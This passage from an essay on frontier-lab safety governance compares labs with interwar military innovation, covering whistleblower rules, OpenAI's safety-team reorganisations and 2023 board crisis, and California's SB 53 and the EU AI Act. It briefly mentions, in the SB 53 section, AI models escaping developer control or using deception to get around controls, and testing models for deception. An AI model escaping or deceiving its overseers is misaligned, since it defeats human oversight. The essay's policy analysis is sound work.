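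Public examples of anyone using the Californian or European provisions are hard to find. This is weak evidence that the provisions fail, because both are new and a successful confidential report may never become public. Starting in 2027, SB 53 requires California's attorney general to publish anonymised information about employees' reports each year. This will give a first idea of whether anyone uses the law, but a count of reports will not show how many changed a lab's practice.

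### What the labs promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria, including "speak-up culture". On that criterion, Anthropic and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90%, Microsoft and xAI 75%, and OpenAI 25%. Most of the others scored 10% or less.

Anthropic promised to let staff report breaches of its policy anonymously to its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees that policy, and to protect them from retaliation. Staff could take complaints about that officer's conduct to the board. Anthropic also said it would not use non-disparagement terms to discourage people from raising safety concerns in public. Microsoft offered anonymity and protection from retaliation through its existing channels. xAI's protections extended to staff who told government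 agencies about imminent threats to the public.

OpenAI lost marks because its framework mentions a whistleblower policy without promising not to retaliate. Its separate *Raising Concerns Policy*, published in 2024, prohibits retaliation and describes an anonymous hotline, so the low score partly reflects which document the researchers graded. The researchers themselves caution that written commitments may not match what a company does, so a high score doesn't guarantee that an employee at Anthropic or xAI finds it easy to object.

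The promises that earned high scores are mostly about protecting the person who reports. G42 comes closest to promising an answer, with its commitment to address reports promptly. Most of these channels deal with breaches of the company's own policy, so they are less obviously useful to someone who thinks the company is following its policy but the policy is too weak.

### The "Right to Warn" letter since 2024

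In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Its four requests of AI companies have had mixed success.

The signatories wanted companies to stop using contracts to prevent criticism about risks. The most progress has been on this demand, through OpenAI's release of former employees from such contracts, Anthropic's promise and SB 53's ban on contracts that block protected disclosures. The signatories also wanted an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. SB 53 gives covered employees an anonymous channel inside the company and requires a summary for directors. Employees can reach a regulator through the AI Office's tool, but no independent body yet has a general duty to receive warnings from every lab.

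Another request was for a culture of open criticism, which is hard to verify from outside. Anthropic staff publicly agreed with Coxon in September 2026, which is some evidence of such a culture at one company. The last request was that companies not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. The European directive can protect these people if they are exposing a breach of the law, but SB 53 does not protect them. Labs have good reasons to resist a broad promise not to retaliate, because the information could also help competitors or attackers.

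None of the four requests was for a written answer by a fixed date, which NRC staff already had. The deadline would have to be short to be useful before a release. The hypothetical engineer raised her warning nine days before launch. Under the NRC's old timetable, she would have received her answer about six months after customers got the model. Even under the new one, her lab would probably have to delay the release by several days to answer her first.

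## Do career paths and the standing of safety teams decide which ideas win?

Even when a rule guarantees an answer to an employee's warning, the people in senior posts still make the decision. Stephen Rosen doubted that mavericks and politicians could reform an armed force. He thought lasting change depended on who rose to senior posts and what they had done earlier in their careers. Applying his theory to a lab means treating the safety, research and product groups as rival branches and asking which of them controls the computers and supplies the people who decide.

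### How an idea becomes a career

*Winning the Next War* describes peacetime innovation as a sequence. First, respected senior officers notice that the world their service must fight in has changed. These officers must have succeeded in the jobs the service already admires. They develop a new theory of victory, which explains what the next war will look like and how the service can win it, and turn it into tasks that units can practise. Then they create a promotion pathway so that officers who are good at those tasks can reach senior rank.

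The last step is slow because a lieutenant who takes up a new weapon may need twenty years to become an admiral, and until then the officers deciding on promotions have mostly built their careers on the old one. Rosen therefore expects a major peacetime innovation to take about a generation. More evidence may not speed it up much, since Rosen found that better intelligence about likely enemies contributed little to innovation. He also found that tight budgets did not make innovation harder.

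At a lab, this might begin with a researcher famous for building capable models, who argues that the lab that can prove its models are under control will win. She would turn that argument into specific tasks, such as testing for deception halfway through every large training run. Then she would make sure that people who did these tasks well went on to lead training runs.

### Moffett's aviators

Rear Admiral William Moffett had the right credentials when he became the first chief of the Bureau of Aeronautics, which Congress created in 1921 to manage naval aviation. He had commanded the battleship Mississippi, where, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command, aviators experimented with flying wheeled aircraft from a wooden deck on top of a gun turret. He was not a pilot. In 1922 he qualified as an aviation observer, a lesser qualification, to meet a requirement Congress had set,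 according to the U.S. Naval Institute.

*United States Naval Aviation 1910–1995*, an official chronology, records that his fliers were unhappy with the limits on how far they could rise. An act of June 24, 1926 removed one of these limits. It gave command of air stations, flying schools and flying units to naval aviators, and command of aircraft carriers to either aviators or observers, according to HistoryCentral.

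The option for observers was important because few pilots were senior enough to command a large ship. Ambitious officers from other branches now had a reason to learn about aircraft. Ernest King earned his wings in 1927, at 48, took command of the carrier Lexington three years later and led the navy in the Second World War. William Halsey qualified at 52. Some pilots who had flown since their twenties resented these latecomers, but the latecomers had the seniority to use carriers as the younger men wanted.

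Moffett also had a theory of victory, which was that carriers could attack on their own. In the early 1930s he used the results of exercises to persuade the navy's leaders of this, as Daniels recounts in *How revisiting naval aviation's lessons can (and cannot) inform military AI innovation*. He was still running the bureau when he died in an airship crash in April 1933. The navy cancelled its next class of battleships after the Battle of Midway in June 1942, according to Military Strategy Magazine. That was 21 years after the bureau opened, or about the generation that Rosen describes.

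Other parts of the story fit Rosen's theory less well. Congress passed the 1926 act on the advice of the board that President Coolidge had appointed after Billy Mitchell's outburst, so civilians, whose influence Rosen plays down, took the most important step in his account. A 1922 naval treaty had also stopped most battleship building and let the navy turn two unfinished battlecruisers into carriers. Daniels adds that the attack on Pearl Harbor arguably forced the navy to rely on carriers by putting so many battleships out of action. Raymond Spruance, who commanded two of the three American carriers at Midway, was not an aviator, although he had Halsey's experienced staff to advise him.

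Daniels overstates the contrast between the American and Japanese navies when he says Japan's failed to develop officers with aviation experience. Admiral Yamamoto had commanded a carrier, and in 1941 Japan probably had the best carrier force in the world.

Trent Hone's *Learning War* gives promotion a smaller role. Hone argues that merit promotion helped the American navy mainly by enabling it to learn from war games, exercises and experiments with doctrine. His subject is surface warfare, so he does not test Rosen's account of carriers directly. But officers can bring to senior posts only what they have already learned, and Moffett's aviators had spent years practising with real ships. The 1926 act probably does more to explain why the navy had senior officers who understood carriers than why it had carriers at all.

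### The infantry gets the tanks

The US Army closed the equivalent career path for tank officers. The National Defense Act of 1920 abolished the wartime Tank Corps and gave its tanks to the infantry, whose leaders wanted them to accompany riflemen. Tank officers now depended on infantrymen for promotion. George Patton went back to the cavalry that year. Dwight Eisenhower had published an article calling for faster and better-armed tanks. He later recalled that his superiors called his ideas wrong and dangerous and threatened to court-martial him if he published more.

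The law gave tanks to the infantry, so the cavalry called its own light tanks "combat cars". Cavalry officers did much of the US Army's work on fast armoured units in the 1930s. The army created a separate Armored Force only in July 1940, weeks after German tanks helped defeat France.

The US army faced other obstacles besides the missing pathway. It had little money, and the country had no likely enemy on its borders. Britain gave tank officers their own permanent corps in 1923, yet its army still entered the Second World War with confused ideas about how tanks should fight alongside infantry and artillery.

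Independence could even do harm. Britain moved its naval fliers into the new Royal Air Force in 1918, and for most of the next twenty years the Royal Navy had few senior officers who understood carriers. Moffett kept his fliers in the navy but gave them their own bureau and a legal claim on commands, while the infantry's tank officers, who were also inside a larger branch, had neither. So the organisation chart alone is a poor guide to whether specialists have any power.

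### Can it now take two years?

Rosen's timetable of a generation is discouraging for anyone who thinks AI is dangerous now, because no frontier lab today has existed that long. Colonel Mykyta Zhuiko of the Ukrainian armed forces argues in *Shaping the Modern Adaptation and Innovation Model* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that the timetable is out of date. In 2022 Ukrainian units used commercial drones to offset Russia's greater numbers. The most successful units attracted money and imitators, and in February 2024 Ukraine made its Unmanned Systems Forces a separate branch. Zhuiko says this was a major innovation by Rosen's own criteria, and that it took about two years of large-scale war. He credits commercial technology, constant battlefield feedback and the threat to the country's survival.

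Promotion was fast too. Zhuiko singles out Robert Brovdi, a businessman before the war, whose unit became the template for Ukraine's drone forces. Brovdi took command of the whole branch in June 2025.

Two years is probably too low, since the fighting began in 2014 and Ukrainian volunteers were already flying drones then. Rosen also treats wartime innovation separately, with its own causes and timetable, so a wartime case is weak evidence against his claims about peacetime innovation. Zhuiko himself concludes that the theory is incomplete, not wrong.

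Labs do promote people at a pace closer to Ukraine's. Johannes Heidecke joined OpenAI as a safety analyst in 2021 and was head of safety systems by 2024 (Stan 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). A generation at a lab may therefore last only three or four years. But safety researchers lack the feedback that combat gives soldiers, who can learn within a day that an idea has failed. People also leave labs as quickly as they rise, so a sponsor may leave before anyone she trained reaches a senior post. Moffett ran his bureau for more than eleven years, while OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted ten months.

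### A fifth of the computers

OpenAI announced that team in July 2023, under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. Its researchers needed computing power much as Moffett's fliers needed aircraft, and OpenAI publicly promised them "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six people familiar with the team who said it never received anything close to that amount.

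One of them said the company had never explained how to calculate the 20%. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023. The promise could have meant 20 units a year or 20 units over four years. If it meant the latter, OpenAI could have given the team 5 units a year, or only 1 or 2 a year for three years and the rest in the fourth, without breaking its promise. Under any of these readings, the team's share of OpenAI's total computing power would have shrunk, because the promise covered only what the company had secured by July 2023 and it kept buying more.

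In practice the team had to seek computing power through the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reviewed every quarter. Researchers could also ask for more between reviews, but executives routinely rejected the team's requests, according to Kahn. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one source said the lack of computing power had blocked its more ambitious ideas. Kahn's sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to his questions, but Leike made the same complaint under his own name when he resigned.

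Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's computing shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman, Altman returned and Sutskever stopped working at OpenAI. They thought the team had lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments over computing power, which would mean its resources depended on one man's standing with his colleagues. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start, in which case even Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, could not get the team what the company had promised. On both accounts, the team had no dependable claim of its own to computing power. Moffett had a firmer claim to planes, because the 1926 act set a target of 1,000 useful ones within five years.

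In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI reassigned the team's roughly 25 remaining members. John Schulman, a co-founder, took over responsibility for the work, but by August Fortune (2024) had listed him among eight more people who had left.

### Safety inside the research group

OpenAI said it was moving the Superalignment researchers into its wider research organisation. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, suggested this could be better than keeping them separate, though he granted critics had good reason to be sceptical. The Royal Navy's experience gives his suggestion some support. Researchers who work beside the people training a model can find a problem while it is still easy to fix, and they may know enough about the training to be taken seriously.

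OpenAI tried a separate team again in September 2024, when it put Joshua Achiam in charge of a new Mission Alignment team, meant to keep the company's work in line with its aim of benefiting humanity. It disbanded the team in February 2026, saying the staff were still doing similar work, and Achiam became chief futurist. 吕 (2026) reports in the Chinese business outlet Yicai (*OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧*) that he lost the right to review new products before launch when he changed roles. It is unclear how much power that right had given him, since OpenAI's 2025 framework leaves release decisions to the chief executive. Achiam announced in July 2026 that he was leaving, and gave no specific reason.

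Achiam had his colleagues' respect. According to 徐 (2026) in *OpenAI权力洗牌*, he asked Elon Musk at a 2018 meeting whether developing advanced AI at Tesla would sacrifice safety, and Musk called him a jackass. Colleagues, some of whom later founded Anthropic, gave him a golden donkey trophy that urged him never to stop being a jackass for the sake of safety. Rosen thinks an innovator needs that kind of respect, but it did not keep Achiam's team going.

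Heidecke left in the same month. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice-president of research and safety. Stan counts this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader. The result could resemble the infantry's control of tanks, with safety staff depending for promotion on someone whose main job is to build better models. A more hopeful reading is that both groups now answer to someone who has done safety research, since Glaese worked at DeepMind on Sparrow, a chatbot trained to follow safety rules.

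When OpenAI then divided up its Preparedness work, Constantin objected that no single team now had a complete overview. The leaders of each subject report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety, so Jain should still have one. But that doesn't mean Jain can get a product leader to wait.

### Who can hold up a release

The panel that reviews OpenAI's test results can only advise, and testimony from 2026 raises doubts about whether an earlier safety board saw every model. In a sworn deposition for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, former chief technology officer Mira Murati said Altman had told her that the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the board's pre-release review. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman was telling the truth. This is one executive's account of a conversation with another,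 given in a bitter lawsuit. But if a chief technology officer could be unsure whether a model had to go through review, a more junior tester had little hope of insisting on it.

Anthropic gave its safety officer stronger formal authority. Under the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer jointly decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough. Anthropic gave the job first to Sam McCandlish and then to Jared Kaplan, both co-founders known for research on how models improve as they grow. They are the sort of people Rosen would choose, since nobody at the company could dismiss them as outsiders. But Kaplan was also chief science officer, so he had to judge the safety of models that his own side of the company had built.

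Google DeepMind has also given safety work to people of high standing. In 2024 it chose Anca Dragan, a professor at Berkeley, to lead a new organisation for AI safety and alignment. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, led a council on the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people at most tasks. In 2025 the company said the council analysed risks and recommended safety measures, which makes it sound more like OpenAI's panel than Anthropic's officer. Public information does not show whether Dragan or Legg has ever stopped a release.

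None of the three companies has published how much of its computing power goes to safety research either, or how many of the people who lead its large training runs have worked on a safety team. The second number would be easy to collect, and a lab could raise it by adopting its own version of the 1926 act, requiring anyone who leads such a run to have spent some months testing models for dangerous behaviour. This would not make a research director an expert, just as the observer's course did not make Moffett one, but she would understand what a tester meant by a bad result.

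### Gates and steering wheels

Specialists in responsible AI, which mostly means preventing bias and unfairness, faced these problems before frontier labs had large safety teams. *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* (Wang, Datta and Dickerson, 2024) is based on interviews with 16 people from 13 companies in summer 2023. Few companies opposed the work, but most neglected it when something more urgent came up. Much of it was voluntary and did not help employees' careers. A company often had only one such team, so an employee who fell out with her manager had no other team to move to. When she left, the company lost her knowledge.

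One interviewee in a study by Wang and colleagues said their team avoided telling anyone to stop and tried to act as a "steering wheel" instead. That is a sensible way to stay included in meetings, but a team that never asks anyone to stop will be out of practice when it needs to. The researchers recruited partly through their own contacts, and their interviewees worked in industries such as finance and entertainment as well as technology, so the study is more useful as history than as a description of today's labs.

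The interviewees were most successful when they could show that their work would help the business. One persuaded a team that wanted more data by arguing that people would talk more to a system that explained itself. Safety research also helped the business at the frontier labs, on a much larger scale. In 2017 safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Leike, Legg and Dario Amodei, helped to show that people could train an AI system by comparing examples of its behaviour and choosing the better one. They wanted a way to give machines goals that are hard to write down. The method later made language models far better at following instructions, and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT.

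Amodei's career is the clearest case of a safety researcher rising to run a lab. He led OpenAI's safety team, became the company's vice-president of research and oversaw the development of GPT-3, then left to found Anthropic, which now trains some of the most capable models. His rise gave safety research much more money and influence than it would otherwise have had, but it didn't produce a lab that trains fewer or weaker models.

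Rosen's theory may fit labs badly on this point. Moffett's aviators wanted the navy to have more aircraft, and each one who was promoted could ask for them. Some safety researchers are in the same position, because their work makes models more reliable and therefore easier to sell. But a researcher who wants to delay the next training run isn't offering the lab a new capability, and if she is promoted to run the lab, she will also become responsible for the revenue the delay would cost.

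## When can boards, courts and governments force a change?

Directors, judges and ministers don't have to earn a lab's revenue, so they may find it easier than its executives do to order a delay. Posen thought armed forces seldom make large changes until similar outsiders step in. In this civilian intervention, elected leaders or their appointees override the military's own preference about doctrine.

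### Why generals might need a push

Posen argues that military officers, like the staff of any large organisation, dislike uncertainty. Nobody knows how well a new way of fighting will work, so officers keep the doctrines they know unless outsiders intervene. They also tend to favour attack, because an attacker can follow his own plan and because offensive forces justify bigger budgets. Politicians mostly leave doctrine to the officers until war looks likely. Then fear of defeat makes ministers examine the doctrine, and if it doesn't suit the country's strategy, they impose another one, with a maverick to advise them.

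A lab's closest equivalent to the military's preference for attack is probably its preference for training ever more capable models, which also brings in money and prestige. If the theory applies to labs, a lab would slow down only when outsiders feared a disaster enough to force it to.

*Understanding Military Doctrinal Change During Peacetime* (Gallo, 2018) gives outsiders a smaller role. The US Army changed its doctrine five times between 1945 and 2001, four of them in peacetime, and civilians seldom ordered it to. Gallo counts four major civilian interventions in the American armed forces in a century. Three reorganised the forces without changing their doctrine. The fourth was President Kennedy's attempt in the early 1960s to make the army prepare for guerrilla wars. The army wrote a counterinsurgency doctrine, but Gallo judges that the army changed in principle and not in practice.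 On the five-step scale of uptake, Kennedy's attempt got as far as a new written rule.

A count of interventions may understate outsiders' influence, because officers who expect ministers to step in can change the doctrine first and so keep control of the details. Gallo notes that Posen himself accepted in 2016 that armed forces use doctrine to manage the risk of intervention. Labs have the same incentive. In 2023, some published safety policies when the British government asked for them, although no law required it.

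### Britain chooses fighters

Posen's best-known example of successful civilian intervention is British air defence. The leaders of the Royal Air Force (RAF) believed in bombing. Sir Hugh Trenchard, its chief through the 1920s, compared air war to football and said that a side that only defended its goal could not win. In 1934 two senior civil servants proposed 25 more squadrons to defend the south-east and the Midlands. Sir Edward Ellington, then the RAF's chief, wanted to complete the bomber force first and saw no need for more than the 17 fighter squadrons already planned.

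The Cabinet overruled him. Neville Chamberlain, then chancellor of the exchequer, rewrote the officials' rearmament plan, cutting the navy's share of the money by 60% and the army's by half, and almost doubling the RAF's. The new scheme provided for 75 squadrons at home by 1940, including 28 fighter squadrons.

In late 1937 Sir Thomas Inskip, the minister for the co-ordination of defence, went further and gave fighters priority over heavy bombers. He bought more fighters than the RAF had asked for, partly because they were cheaper and easier to build, according to The Strategy Bridge's *Interwar Airpower, Grand Strategy, and Military Innovation*. In the summer of 1940 those fighters, guided by radar, stopped the German air force from winning control of the sky over southern England.

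In Posen's account, British ministers who feared a German attack imposed a defensive doctrine on a reluctant RAF. They relied on a maverick officer, Sir Hugh Dowding, who ran Fighter Command from its creation in 1936. The Strategy Bridge's *Innovation Determinants of the World’s First Integrated Air Defense System* takes a similar view, calling the priority given to fighters "a colossal shift" that began air defence innovation in earnest.

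### What the airmen had already built

Alexander argues in *‘Despised and Neglected’?* that the RAF had been building this defence for more than a decade. After the German air raids of 1917, Britain had put London's guns, searchlights and fighters under a single commander. Planners revived the scheme in 1922, when the government began to worry about the French air force. By 1925 Britain had the world's only integrated air defence system. Observers telephoned reports of approaching aircraft to one headquarters, which passed them on to the guns and fighters. The planners put the fighters' zone 35 miles inland to give the fighters time to take off and climb to 14,000 feet before enemy aircraft reached it.

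In 1923 the Cabinet approved a home force of 52 squadrons, and Trenchard called meetings to divide them up. He proposed 39 squadrons of bombers and 13 of fighters. He said planners should first decide what the attack needed and then give the remainder to the defence. Four of his senior officers wanted more fighters, proposing between 14 and 20 squadrons. Trenchard settled on 35 bomber squadrons and 17 fighter squadrons, almost exactly the average of the four officers' proposals.

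The RAF also tested the system. In the 1927 exercise, the defenders intercepted half of the raids. The next year, only nine of 57 daytime bomber raids evaded them. In 1931, fighters that waited on the ground until controllers sent them up intercepted 83% of daytime raids on London and 46% of night raids.

The minutes of Trenchard's meetings and the exercise reports support Alexander's account, though he is an RAF group captain writing in the service's own journal and might be expected to defend it. The exercises make the system look somewhat better than it was, because intercepting a bomber is easier than shooting it down, and bombers kept getting faster. By 1933 the commander of Britain's air defences, Sir Robert Brooke-Popham, was warning that ground observers could no longer give his fighters enough time. The RAF was testing 200-foot-long concrete "acoustic mirrors" to pick up the sound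 of engines, with limited success.

The answer was radar, which a committee of scientists under Henry Tizard began to consider in early 1935. Tizard had visited Brooke-Popham's headquarters the previous October to discuss "electrical" methods of detection, and when radar arrived the RAF already had a control system that could use the warnings. Both facts count against Posen's view that useful work began with the committee. Dowding was also an insider, having been the senior officer in charge of the RAF's supply and research since 1930.

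Still, Alexander's own evidence shows ministers overruling the head of the air force in 1934. They changed the planned number of fighter squadrons more than the share of fighters in the force. The country had only 13 fighter squadrons at the time and the Cabinet wanted 28, but fighters made up 37% of the squadrons in its plan, compared with 33% in Trenchard's. Inskip's decision in 1937 did change the balance.

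The RAF case supports a narrower version of Posen's theory. Ministers could make the RAF buy more of something its chiefs undervalued because other airmen had already designed it, practised it and shown that it worked. Inskip probably could not have ordered the whole system into existence less than three years before the Battle of Britain. Similarly, a board that wants a lab to delay a release is in a much better position if somebody inside has already worked out what the staff, customers and computers would do during the delay.

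### The army reads the same orders differently

Inskip's review also included orders for the army. According to Peden's *Problems of Setting Strategic Priorities*, it ranked the country's military tasks. Protecting Britain from air attack and keeping its trade routes open came first, then defending the empire, and last helping European allies on land. The army was therefore supposed to favour its anti-aircraft units over the force it might send to France.

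The War Office, which ran the army, kept to the new spending limits but cut the anti-aircraft programme by more than it cut the expeditionary force. Its top general, Lord Gort, persuaded ministers that anti-aircraft guns could not have absolute priority over field guns, which foreign artillery could outrange. In March 1938 a Treasury official complained that the War Office was "clinging to" an army for a continental war. Ministers controlled total spending, but the generals strongly influenced what the money bought and used that influence to protect the mission they believed in.

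Outsiders who force a change can be right about one danger and wrong about another, and the generals had a point here. Early in 1939 Chamberlain, by then prime minister, gave way to French pressure and began preparing the army to fight in Europe after all. Alexander considers Britain's failure to support France properly in 1940 the great flaw in Chamberlain's strategy. The decision that gave Britain enough fighter aircraft also contributed to that failure.

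### Who controls the money?

Avant (1994), in *Political Institutions and Military Change*, asks why some governments control their armies better than others. She compares the US Army in Vietnam with the British army in the Boer War and in Malaya in the 1950s. An American president commands the army but Congress pays for it, so officers who disliked Kennedy's ideas about guerrilla war could resist him. Britain's civilian leaders were less divided. They had rewarded officers who responded well to new threats, so officers adapted without waiting for detailed orders.

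An organisation does not always benefit when the bodies that oversee it disagree. *More Is Not Always Better* (Harnly, 2021) examines disputes between the president and Congress over the US Air Force. In 2013 the Air Force wanted to save about $4.2 billion by retiring the A-10, an ageing ground-attack aircraft. President Obama agreed, but members of Congress with A-10 bases in their districts did not, and Congress banned the retirement by law. The Air Force could not exploit the disagreement because only Congress could decide how it spent its money.

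Harnly also predicts that an order leaves less freedom to those who carry it out when it is specific, takes effect soon, lasts a long time and can be enforced. The A-10 ban had all four features. The Air Force had also opposed the 2019 law that created the Space Force, but that law was vague about tasks and allowed years for some of them, so the Air Force largely chose how to carry it out.

These ideas apply quite well to a lab, which may answer to directors, investors, the company that supplies its computers, two or three governments and the courts. An overseer's power to force a change depends on whether it controls something the lab can't do without.

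### OpenAI's five days

On paper, OpenAI's directors had more power over their chief executive than most boards have over theirs. They ran a charity that controlled the business, and their duty was to the charity's mission of benefiting humanity, not to investors. They fired Sam Altman on November 17, 2023, but he was back five days later.

The board had trouble finding out what was going on in the company. Helen Toner, a director, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that she learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter and wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). Another director, Tasha McCauley, described resistance to oversight, lies and repeated crises. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Altman denied trying to deceive the board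 and spoke of "misunderstandings" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*, 2026).

The directors relied on two senior insiders for better information. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He approached Toner and wrote the independent directors a 52-page memo that drew heavily on material from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Murati complained that Altman told one person one thing and another the opposite, as reported in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Both were much like Posen's mavericks, because they knew the organisation from inside and were willing to help its overseers.

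The board made Murati interim chief executive, but she was soon in touch with Altman and working for his return. When he asked her by text whether things were going well or badly, she replied "Sam this is very bad", according to Fortune (2026). Within three days Sutskever had signed a petition to reinstate Altman, whom he had just voted to fire. The Slop News, a weak source, reports that he called this a "Hail Mary" to save the company.

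More than 700 of about 770 employees signed that petition, threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft, which had invested $10 billion in OpenAI that year and was now offering them all jobs. McCauley heard that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had been phoning employees and telling them there had been "an evil coup". The board had said in public only that Altman was "not consistently candid", so staff had little other information. Many also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. Some were surely just loyal to a leader who had treated them well.

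OpenAI's board had the legal power to fire Altman, but it could not supply the computers and salaries the company needed, as Microsoft could. By contrast, a British minister who overruled an air marshal could pay for the aircraft he wanted. The American Bazaar (2026) reports that at the trial OpenAI played testimony from McCauley and Murati to show that the company's leaders had thought massive outside investment was necessary. If so, the directors had accepted that OpenAI would depend on outside investors, which made their main power very difficult to use.

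Better preparation might have helped. The directors told Microsoft only minutes before the announcement. They could also have published examples of what they objected to, or made sure in advance that Murati would stand by them. But they feared that Altman would find out and organise against them, so preparing openly had risks too.

A law firm that reviewed Altman's firing for OpenAI's new board concluded that the previous directors had lost trust in him and had not acted over product safety or the pace of development, according to OpenAI's March 2024 summary. Trust still affects safety, because directors can't act on a warning that never reaches them. Toner has said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.

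The failed firing brought no lasting improvement in lab practice and probably left OpenAI with weaker oversight. Toner and McCauley left the board. Rosie Campbell, who worked on a team preparing for the risks of very advanced AI, testified that their replacements lacked the same kind of safety experience, The Mendocino Voice reports. In late 2024, OpenAI told Campbell's team that it was being dissolved.

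### What the attorneys general could withhold

The attorneys general of Delaware and California had more success with OpenAI in 2025 because it needed their consent. OpenAI is a Delaware charity based in California, and both officials can act to protect a charity's assets. OpenAI wanted to turn its business arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with shareholders whose directors must also weigh a stated public purpose. Part of a large SoftBank investment depended on OpenAI finishing this by the end of the year. The need for investors' money, which had worked against the board in 2023, now gave OpenAI a reason to settle with the attorneys general quickly.

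OpenAI had at first planned to end the charity's control of the business. It dropped that idea in May 2025 after talks with both offices. In October the attorneys general, Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California, agreed not to oppose the rest of the plan, on several conditions:

- The charity appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission and not the shareholders' returns.
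- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the charity and can require protective measures, up to stopping the release of a model.
- The committee's chair may attend meetings of the company's board but cannot be a member of it.

These conditions changed OpenAI's written rules, and the committee's power to stop a release is much stronger than the internal safety panel's power to advise. It is unclear whether the conditions have changed OpenAI's practice. Public examples of the committee stopping a model are hard to find, and an outsider could not tell whether OpenAI had delayed a model because it expected the committee to object.

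The committee also shares some of the old board's weaknesses. It depends on the company for information, and nearly all the charity's directors also sat on the company's board when the conditions took effect. In Harnly's terms, the conditions are durable and the attorneys general can enforce them, but they are not specific about how dangerous a model must be before the committee stops it.

Musk's lawsuit tried to go further, accusing OpenAI's leaders of betraying its charitable purpose. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI in May 2026, and the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed the claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The case did lead former directors and executives to describe the events of 2023 under oath.

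### California asks for documents

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and barred them from releasing any that posed an unreasonable risk of mass harm. Newsom asked a group of experts for advice instead. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), took no position on any bill but recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which developers would have to publish information about their systems and outsiders would be able to check it. The report found "systemic opacity" in the industry on matters such as testing before release.

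SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, follows much of this advice. Besides its whistleblower clauses, it requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any significant change within 30 days. When they release a new model, they must publish a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks, and they must regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using models internally. They must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, though the definition is narrow. A developer may not have to report a model that escapes its control and hurts nobody, unless the model also used deception to get around controls in a way that made a catastrophe more likely.

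The law has changed what labs write. For example, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to comply with it. Most large labs had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so the law's main effect was to make those commitments legally binding. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is tiny for OpenAI, which KTVU says is worth $852 billion, but an official finding that the company had broken its own safety rules would hurt it more than the fine.

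An early dispute shows how hard such a finding could be to get. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity, and its framework seemed to require safeguards against misalignment for models at that level. Because OpenAI had written the framework, it could also say what the requirement meant. It said that it had complied, that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant the requirement only for models that could also work alone for long periods.

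SB 53 has therefore reached the third step of uptake, but it is hard to find evidence that it has changed a decision to train or release a model. It may still have made staff more careful about what they test and record, in ways outsiders would not see.

### Europe can take a model off the market

The European Union's AI Act requires more. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to test them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. From August 2026, the European Commission can enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's sale or have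 it withdrawn.

In principle, the EU has the kind of power that OpenAI's board lacked in 2023, because the labs want European customers. The labs that signed the code agreed to give the EU's AI Office a report on each such model, so the European rules have changed documents and probably some testing procedures. The power to fine is only a few months old, so it is not yet clear whether a lab would give up a profitable release because of it.

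The act mainly governs models that companies put on the European market, so its rules are weaker for a model that a lab does not release. They would do little about the internal use that worries some of the labs' employees.

American authorities also disagree, much as Avant would expect. California requires safety disclosures, but in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with his policy. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that Trump has encouraged companies to police themselves, while showing some openness to more guardrails. In early 2026 the Defense Department punished Anthropic for keeping limits on how the military could use its models. Civilian intervention can push a lab to loosen its safety rules as well as to tighten them.

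### Asking a judge to stop everything

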